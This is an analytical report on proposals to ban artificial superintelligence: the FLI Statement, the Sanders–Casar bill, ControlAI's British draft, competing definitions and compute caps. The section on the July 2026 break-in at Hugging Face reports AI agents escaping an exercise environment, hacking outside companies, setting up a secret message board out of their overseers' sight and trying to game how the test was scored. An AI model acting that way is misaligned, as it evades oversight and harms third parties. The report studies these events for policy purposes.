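# Whether a ban on superintelligence can be defined, verified and enforced

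## What has been proposed, and what a ban would have to achieve

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches human ability across most such tasks. No company has publicly demonstrated a superintelligent system, but several say they aim to build one. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to ban it. They mainly fear that people would lose control of such a system, possibly leading to human extinction, though some also cite mass unemployment and threats to national security.

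The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published in October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". The definition at the head of this section comes from a short paragraph of context that the institute printed above that sentence. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), used a slightly less demanding definition, under which superintelligence need only beat all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's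 national security adviser Susan Rice. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement in late 2025.

The same institute made a different request in an open letter in March 2023. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to step in only if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily, and the laboratories did not stop. Because the letter named a model and a period, readers could tell roughly what the pause would cover and when it would end. The 2025 Statement sets no time limit and names no existing model as a threshold. It calls for a ban on one kind of system, which may be years away, until two conditions hold, and it leaves ordinary AI development alone.

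People disagree about how strong a demand the statement makes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. The wording also allows a much stricter reading, because it states a principle without setting rules. It contains no test a court could apply, and it names no regulator, penalty or method of inspection. Others have since tried to supply these details.

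### The drafts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest draft, a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, moves large stocks of AI chips into monitored facilities and forbids research that leads towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They concede that this would mean forgoing useful AI, ending the United States' lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

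In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere.

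The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system in the United Kingdom. It would also have ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and abilities that lead towards such a system. ControlAI calls the domestic ban a first step towards an international agreement in *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

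### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill is law or close to becoming law. Before proposing the superintelligence ban, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would stop the building of new data centres until Congress legislates on the dangers of AI. He and Casar announced the ban on 3 September, before releasing its full text. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that their announcement cited the case in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

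Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later, as The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate bill went to the commerce committee and the House bill to the oversight committee. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the legislation, but Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder AI rules.

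The Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, so Republican control is about to end. A day later Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House bill's original backers, called for a ban on superintelligence (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). She wants it at the top of the party's agenda on "day 1".

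Despite the Democrats' win, the two bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers. The win gives the Democrats control of the committees, so they can hold hearings and bring a new version to a vote. They may not do so, because the ban comes from the party's progressive wing. If a new version passed, Donald Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His Executive Order 14409 already rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

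Landes counts roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. The worries behind them were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so voters were not clearly asking for a ban on superintelligence.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented ControlAI's bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills very rarely pass, because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, the government indicated the same day that it would not support the bill, though it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister,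 Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and seek a treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported the government's position that the bill is not the right approach.

Parliament set the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principle, for Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day. Ten Minute Rule bills are usually low on a Friday's list, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by calling out an objection. After a successful second reading, the bill would still have had to pass its remaining stages in the Commons and all its stages in the House of Lords.

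British politics has since moved partly in the campaigners' favour. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee wants an AI safety bill in the next session and a regulator able to pause high-risk training. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and called this a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his proposal for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The government now shares much of ControlAI's view of the problem, but it still declines to back a ban on superintelligence, which is not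 among the four guardrails.

### How developers make and run a model

Where a law could intervene depends on how developers produce these systems. A current AI model is a calculation containing hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model computes a guess at the next token, and a program measures how wrong the guess was and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. This happens over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems, such as writing a program that runs. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can tell with certainty from the weights how a model will act in situations unlike its training.

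Once training is over, the developer fixes the weights and puts the model to use, a stage called inference. When a user types a question, the model runs its calculation once for each token of the answer. A large training run may occupy thousands of chips for months, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Inference often uses the same kinds of chip as training, so an inspector who finds a busy data centre does not yet know whether it is being used for training or inference.

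"Compute" is the processing power that either stage uses. The unit for a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at about six operations for each weight and each token of training text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, two to make the guess and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion weights (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10¹³) therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference involves only the guess, so the same 100-billion-weight model uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it reads or writes.

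The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of operations it performs, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, the chip that policy papers commonly use as a yardstick, can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typical of training, and training runs might get 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep a thousand H100s busy for about a month. Drafters use this unit because a run of that size is large, expensive and fairly visible. The treaty draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while the American pause would begin at 10²⁵.

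### Why a ban has to act early

Most prohibitions concern things that already exist. A chemist, for example, can test a seized powder against a known drug. No superintelligent system exists yet to use for comparison, and if the sponsors of a ban are right about the danger, the police could not seize the first one. A law that applied only once such a system was running would therefore come too late.

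Waiting until just before that point is hardly safer. Developers learn what a model can do by training and then testing it, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. AI systems might also take over AI research. Each generation could then build a better one, and the step from AGI to something far beyond human ability might take months or a few years. The treaty draft is therefore meant to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate the research. Under ControlAI's bill, which follows the same logic, ministers would monitor who receives computing resources and prescribe precautions against improving certain AI skills, such as hacking. Anyone who intentionally worked on automating AI research would commit an offence.

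The earlier a law applies, the more harmless work it restricts. Chips that could train a superintelligence also run ordinary software, and a model that is good at breaking into computers is also good at finding security flaws that need fixing.

National law is also limited because developers in other countries can catch up. The treaty's drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These are rough guesses, but they explain why both national bills contain a clause about international agreement.

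A working ban would therefore have to accomplish all of the following, and there is an objection to each.

1. Define the forbidden system clearly enough that developers know when they are breaking the law. Critics reply that nobody can define a thing that nobody has seen.
2. Limit something measurable in its place, most likely compute. Methods improve every year, the objection runs, so developers will reach the same ability with less compute and any fixed number will go stale.
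3. License and test the systems that remain legal, and punish those who evade the rules. Opponents answer that this would slow the country that adopts it and help its rivals.
4. Check what other countries do with their chips and data centres. Sceptics doubt that rival powers would admit inspectors, or that inspectors would find a hidden site.
5. Check that researchers are not finding ways around the limits. Ideas, unlike chips, leave little for an inspector to count.
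6. Deal with a country that refuses to join, or that joins and cheats. No one, on this objection, can make a nuclear-armed great power obey.
7. State when the ban ends. The Statement's two conditions have no threshold, so critics say that nobody could tell when they had been met.

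## How to define the system that is banned

Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and the many definitions of it would ban quite different systems, which makes a ban difficult to draft. The Statement on Superintelligence compares the system with people, the British bill describes the damage it could do, and an earlier US Senate bill requires it to have several properties at once.

### Better than whom, and at what

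The oldest approach is to define superintelligence by comparison with people. In the 1960s the British mathematician I.J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). The Statement's wording is close to a later definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of an intellect that "greatly exceeds" humans in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted by Rafizadeh in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*).

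The American sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also define the banned system by comparing it with people, but they changed the definition within three weeks. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, uses only "exceeds". The two versions also differ in how many fields the system must master.

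| Wording | Whom it must beat | By how much | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1960s | any person, however clever | surpass | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom | humans | greatly exceed | virtually all domains of interest |
| Statement, October 2025 | all humans | significantly outperform | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| US summary, 3 September 2026 | humans | match or exceed | a broad range of domains or tasks |
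| US release, 23 September 2026 | humans | exceed | most domains |

Whether the ban covers AGI depends on the word "match". An AGI matches people by definition, so the earlier summary can be criticized for proposing to permanently ban AGI under the name of superintelligence. That ban might even have covered an existing model. OpenAI released Astra on the day the summary came out, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

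The bill as introduced follows the later wording. The Standard describes the House text as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Cappelletti, whose agency received the bill before the rest of the press, also wrote of a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. This part of the bill would therefore not ban an AGI that only equals people, though the separate ban on precursors might still cover it.

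Neither American version specifies which humans to compare against. "Human cognitive performance" could be that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person in the world. A model that writes better code than most adults but worse code than a good programmer exceeds human performance only on the first reading. The Statement's "all humans" avoids this ambiguity because the machine has to outperform the best person in every field.

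Breadth is harder to define because there is no agreed list of cognitive domains. If a regulator listed 100 domains and a model beat the best human in 60 of them, the model would pass a test of "most" but fall far short of "essentially all". If the regulator then split mathematics into thirty specialities, a model that was good at mathematics would score much higher even though its abilities hadn't changed. The choice of list matters because current abilities are uneven. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which draws on the International AI Safety Report 2026, today's systems solve advanced mathematics problems but still make basic errors in projects with many steps.

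A definition can also be so demanding that nothing would ever meet it. Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London who has built a test for superintelligence, told Nautilus in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that a superintelligent system "would have to be superhuman and flawless". A ban that used this definition would allow a machine that made one mistake in a million. Zenil also sees no clear boundary between AGI and superintelligence, and notes that some people count AGI as a form of superintelligence.

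A ban also has to define what counts as one system. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told CBS News that a "massive cluster of AIs" that together were smarter than all of humanity "would certainly count". A law that tested one copy of a model at a time would miss that cluster. Developers already run many copies together, so a statute would need to say whether its test applies to the model alone or to as many copies as the owner can afford to run.

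### What the system could do

A comparison with humans may also measure the wrong thing, because a machine might take control while remaining hopeless at poetry.

ControlAI's British draft leaves out the comparison with human ability. Clause 3 covers an AI system that could do grave harm to national security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The term "AI system" covers anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. A narrow program that could only cripple military networks might therefore qualify as a superintelligence, while a system that outdid every living mathematician but posed no threat to the state would not.

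The American bill also has a harm test as an alternative to its performance test. A system qualifies if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it doesn't beat people across most domains. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues similarly counts an AI as superintelligence if it could plan and successfully carry out humanity's destruction.

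The British threshold is the lowest of these, because serious damage to one country's security is much less severe than the end of human control. The American summary of 3 September also set a low threshold. It covered systems that could disempower humanity "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and forged videos might undermine a government without disempowering anyone. The release of 23 September kept "overthrowing" but dropped "undermining".

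All these tests concern what a system can do, which depends partly on what people connect it to. A model that cannot neutralise a police force from an isolated computer might do a good deal of damage with internet access, money and a few thousand copies of itself. None of the definitions specifies how much access an assessor should assume, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

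### Several properties at once

Another approach is to define the banned system by a combination of properties. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Autonomy here means acting without supervision, and generality means the range of tasks a system can do. A program that predicts how proteins fold is highly intelligent in Aguirre's sense but neither general nor very autonomous, so he would not restrict it.

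The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025, works in much the same way. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Its definition of superintelligence combines long-running autonomy, performance at or above the human level across most domains, and a capacity for self-modification that could put the system beyond human control. Because a system must meet all three criteria, the definition can include systems that only match human performance without covering every AGI.

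Casar's own explanation of his ban also sounds like a combination. In an NPR interview with Leila Fadel, which the Ohio station WYSO carried as *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he described superintelligence as AI that becomes smarter than humans, that people cannot control, that can defy commands to turn off and that could develop weapons of mass destruction. His bill is broader because it joins its performance test and its harm test with "or", so a controllable system that exceeded people across most domains would still be illegal.

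Banning only a combination of properties spares more of the useful technology, but developers can avoid the ban by removing one property. A company could sell a general and very intelligent model that only answers questions. A customer could then add autonomy with a fairly simple program that feeds the model's answers back to it as instructions and lets it use a computer. The summary of 3 September addressed this by covering any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities, but the release of 23 September left that phrase out. The phrase would close the gap, though what counts as "easily" is a judgement that changes as tools improve.

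### The objection to defining by outcome

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025), technology lawyer Katalina Hernández argues that definitions by harm are the wrong place to start. She criticizes proposals to ban any AI that "could lead to human extinction". In her view, a law that identifies the banned system by its final result can't be applied until that result has occurred, and after extinction nobody would be left to apply it.

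That version of the argument overstates the problem with the two bills, because a developer would break the British or American law by building a system with the capability, even if the system never used it. But it would still be hard to prove that a system has the capability. The surest way to learn whether a machine can overpower a government is to watch it try, and the results of any less dangerous test could be disputed. Until then, the developer can say in good faith that its model has no such ability, and by the time the evidence is good enough for a court, the model can already do the harm.

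Hernández's second complaint is that companies will exploit grey areas in the law. She compares them with multinationals that avoid tax up to the legal limit and so avoid perhaps 80 per cent of what the law meant them to pay. A country can tolerate losing that much tax, but an AI ban that developers "80% avoided" would be useless. She expects legislators to copy the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits selling and using certain systems rather than developing them, and whose main sanction is a fine that a rich company can treat as a business cost. Both bills are tougher than she feared, because they cover development and threaten individuals with prison.

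She would ban named precursors, with thresholds precise enough that liability applies before any catastrophe and regardless of intent. Other laws already work like this. A company can breach European data protection law by securing its files badly, even if nobody steals them, and an exporter can break American law by supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the exporter intended. She suggests, only as illustrations, banning AI that can copy itself without help, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically. She warns that if nobody defines such precursors precisely, legislators will fall back on limits on compute.

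She takes nuclear arms control as her model, with its thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Those thresholds are a little less firm than this comparison makes them look, because the amounts of plutonium and uranium are inspectors' estimates of roughly what one bomb requires, and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. The larger difference is that an inspector can weigh plutonium, but no one has a unit for measuring deception.

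### Banning the precursors instead

Sanders and Casar have already done part of what Hernández asks. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, explains how the introduced text works. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment inside the developer's own company counts. Reason and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

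- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development;
- the capacity to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means helping people do it better than they could alone;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity for a system to modify its own functions.

The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists it among the capabilities that the version announced on 3 September would prohibit.

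Schlangen objects that systems already in use have these traits. He quotes the sponsors, who said in their release of 23 September that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. He also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen concedes that one could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

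This reading of the text is hard to fault. The ban on deception may reach even further than he says. It could cover a poker program that bluffs, because bluffing deceives human opponents, though nobody thinks such a program is a step towards overthrowing a government. A court might exempt the program by citing the words "could lead to" superintelligence, but the sponsors would then be relying on the judge to correct their list.

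They might reply that the bill is meant to catch the most advanced systems. When he introduced it, Casar said it would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* points out that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and a small customer-service model may well show none of the traits.

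But this defence fits Casar's description better than it fits the clause. He describes AI that develops new AI *instead of* humans, and no company has yet achieved fully autonomous development of a successor. The clause covers AI that *greatly accelerates* human researchers, which may well exist already. If a company used a model to write most of its research code while its staff chose the experiments, it would fall outside Casar's description but quite possibly within his bill.

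Legislators have begun to look for a narrower ban. Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. Yet the existing bill uses the term only once and, according to Schlangen, never defines it. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input", as Common Dreams reported in *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. That wording would exempt a company whose staff still choose the experiments, and might also exempt one whose staff approve whatever the model proposes.

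### The British version

ControlAI's draft treats existing systems differently. It has ministers list four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. The draft criminalises activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills, meaning one that an expert in testing AI would consider meaningful. Merely possessing a model that has such a skill is not a crime, so a developer could keep running the hacking model it already has but could not set out to build a better one.

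The British definitions are also narrower than the American ones. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", with no person meaningfully directing the important steps. The American bill lists deceiving humans, but the British draft requires an ability to get people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public, so it would not cover the poker program. It also exempts speech that human rights law protects.

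This largely answers Schlangen's complaint about models already in use, but it shifts the burden to their successors. A company that wanted its next model to find security flaws for hospitals would be improving the same skill that an attacker wants. The draft expressly rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial.

It also has the kind of grey zone that Hernández predicts. The draft separately bans work on automated AI research, but only where the AI acts with "material autonomy". An AI does not have that autonomy if a person has specified or approved its objectives and methods before each material stage. A laboratory could try to avoid the ban by having an engineer approve every stage with a click. The clause on precursor skills guards against this by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The clause on automated research does not include those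 words, though they would probably matter most there.

### A test case: the break-in at Hugging Face

These definitions can be tested against the OpenAI incident that the American sponsors cite. In July 2026 OpenAI was running unreleased models through a hacking exercise in an environment that it believed to be isolated. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other publicly available services. According to a Washington Post account that Common Dreams quotes in *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*, a swarm of agents was looking for the answers to a test. They set up a secret message board, and OpenAI worked out what they had done only after the attack. METR investigated in August and thought that the agents were mainly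 trying to find out how the exercise was scored. It estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

Suppose that each definition had been in force, and that a regulator had examined the models on 1 July.

The Statement's definition would not have covered the 1,200 agents, then or later. Breaking into a company does not show that they outperform all humans at essentially everything. Even if they count as one system, as Tegmark's view of clusters allows, they are not smarter than the whole of humanity. The American test of disempowering humanity would not have covered them either, even after the attack. Under clause 3 of the British draft, the break-in would have given a prosecutor some basis for a case, because the agents had got past human controls. But those controls belonged to companies, not to an army or a police force, and the prosecutor would still have had to show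 a threat to national security.

The two American definitions based on performance might have given different answers. A regulator could have argued from ordinary test results that the models matched people across "a broad range" of tasks, which would have been enough to meet the 3 September wording before anything went wrong. The other definition uses "exceeds" and "most domains", so the company would have disputed whether the same results met it, and might well have won.

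Definitions that depend on autonomy or control would have worked mainly in hindsight. OpenAI believed it had contained the models, so on 1 July it would have told the regulator that they were under control. It could hardly have said so after the attack. Even then, Hawley's bill would probably not have applied, because the accounts of the incident don't show the models modifying themselves.

The American ban on precursors would have covered the models before anyone was harmed. OpenAI was running them through a hacking exercise, and a regulator who saw the results could have known that they had a listed trait. (How reliably tests can detect such traits is a separate problem.) Their ability to deceive would have been clearer afterwards, once the secret message board was found.

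Under the British draft, OpenAI's exercise would count as an activity designed to improve a precursor skill if it trained the models to hack better, but not if it only measured how well they already hacked. Most accounts describe the exercise as a test, but Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, refers to training in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. A prosecutor would need the company's records to establish which it was.

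A ban on hacking ability would have worked in time, unlike bans based on most of the more ambitious definitions, but it would also have banned a great deal else. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing used AI to find thousands of previously undetected security flaws, and the precursor list would have stopped that work too.

Crowcroft doubts that the incident is much evidence of the models' power. He calls it "incompetence on both sides" and says that the models were not properly sandboxed, meaning sealed off from outside systems. Bad containment does not explain how the agents broke into another company once they were out. But he is right to raise a problem for definitions based on control, because whether a model can be controlled depends partly on how good the barrier around it is. A legislator worried about escapes may therefore do better to regulate the barrier.

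### How much precision the law needs

Supporters of a ban have several replies to the charge that they cannot define what they want to ban.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, asked in a passage that Hernández quotes whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are really a problem when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions everywhere. Juries decide whether someone was reckless without a formula for recklessness. The British draft uses a similar standard. Its test is whether a reasonable person with the developer's knowledge, expertise and resources would have gone ahead despite the risk. This is a good answer to the claim that no law is possible without a scientific definition of intelligence, but it does not help with late discovery, because a jury hears the case after the event.

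Hernández replies that society can recover from a wrong verdict in a murder trial but not from a mistake about superintelligence. That is true, but it could equally be a reason to draft the law broadly and accept that it will stop some harmless projects. The burden would fall on the people prosecuted. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and defendants facing up to 20 years in prison would have a strong reason to challenge the ban on those grounds.

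A law can also consider intent. The main British offence covers people who intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system, and a prosecutor can prove that purpose before the system exists. This is the best answer to the problem of grey zones, because a company that redesigns its model to stay just inside the rules still has the same purpose, and its emails and investor pitches may reveal it. Requiring intent also protects the hospital researcher who never meant to build such a system. But a careful company will stop using the word "superintelligence". ControlAI's drafters tried to address this by counting work on precursor skills as helping to develop superintelligence, which puts the hospital researcher back at risk.

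The law can instead leave the details to experts. Under the British draft, ministers could add skills to the list by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and could set thresholds that count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement. The American bill would create a department with a scientific advisory board. A published list gives developers fair warning, and officials can revise it as the technology changes. But it will not end evasion. The 1994 American ban on assault weapons named particular guns and listed forbidden features, and manufacturers removed those features and kept selling similar rifles. Experts also cannot list a capability that nobody has noticed yet.

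The last reply applies only to the Statement. Its signatories were making a demand, which doesn't need the precision of a statute, just as campaigners against nuclear weapons did not have to specify quantities of plutonium. This is fair and answers much of the criticism of the Statement's wording, but it doesn't defend the two bills, because their sponsors were drafting law.

A slogan still needs a word that people understand in roughly the same way, and President Trump has made that harder. In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he said that American government documents would from then on say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, in Common Dreams, described him as apparently unaware that the word already had a specific meaning. He also promised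 in the speech to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

The legal effect is probably small, because statutes supply their own definitions and a president cannot rewrite those that Congress has passed. The political effect could be larger. In federal documents "superintelligence" now covers a spam filter as well as a machine that could overthrow the government, so an opponent can describe a ban on superintelligence as a ban on AI. Casar often cites a poll by the progressive group Data for Progress in which about 70 per cent of Americans supported an immediate ban on artificial superintelligence. A pollster who repeats the question will have to explain the term. Journalists already have to. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams had to add, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, that he did not mean the president's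 word for AI.

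## Compute caps as a measurable substitute for a definition

A developer and a regulator could agree much sooner on how many operations a model takes to train than on whether it deceives people or outperforms them in most fields, which they could dispute for years. They could even agree before training starts, because the company has to choose the model's size and reserve the chips by then. With a compute cap, a developer can therefore know in advance whether a project is legal, which few definitions of superintelligence allow.

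Anthony Aguirre argues for compute caps in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He points out that software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, while the chips for a large training run are expensive and extremely hard to make. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium. He concedes that compute is only "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk", so a cap can fail if compute is a poor measure of capability or capability is a poor measure of risk.

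### The limits in each text

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed an early version of compute caps in *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The paper sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10²⁴ FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" at 10²¹ FLOP. Countries that joined would ban both armies and companies from exceeding the higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits.

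Aguirre would cap the total compute behind a system at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which it runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would report their figures once a system reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

Bills in Congress use compute to define which systems they cover. Senator Hawley's evaluation bill, S. 2938, applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket's summary, their developers would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not deploy the system until they complied, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on systems above a compute threshold until a federal review process exists. Landes puts that threshold at 10²⁵ operations, but Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill doesn't include a number.

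| Proposal | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10²¹ FLOP | safeguards required |
| | 10²⁴ FLOP | development, possession and use banned |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | reporting required |
| | 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | banned |
| Hawley's bill, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | federal testing required |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²² FLOP | approval and monitoring of new training |
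| | 10²⁴ FLOP | new training banned |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | development paused |
| ControlAI's British bill, 2026 | none | ministers monitor suppliers |

Miotti proposed a fixed compute limit in 2023, but the British bill by his organisation, ControlAI, has none. Clause 4 would require the Home Secretary to list compute as a "precursor resource", meaning a measurable input essential to developing superintelligence. The bill defines compute as the capacity of chips designed or configured mainly for AI, which excludes the average office computer. Under clause 12, ministers would designate the important suppliers. Each supplier would record who received compute, how much and, as far as it knew, for what purpose. It would also report its total capacity and the share that went to each large customer.

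The Home Secretary could then order someone to stop using the chips. Clause 26 allows this if the person has broken the law or is likely to, and carrying on would risk contributing to a superintelligent system. Clause 29 allows an emergency order even if nobody has broken a rule. The order can last up to six months, and the minister can renew it.

Because the bill sets no numerical limit, it won't go out of date as quickly, but developers can't tell from it how large a training run is too large. The register may also miss laboratories that train models on their own chips. The bill covers companies that control compute as well as those that sell it, but the register lists the people to whom a company makes compute available, and such a laboratory might have no customers to list.

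### From operations to chips

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100 in training, does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 289,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. For 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer would need a million chips for 29 days, or 100,000 for more than nine months.

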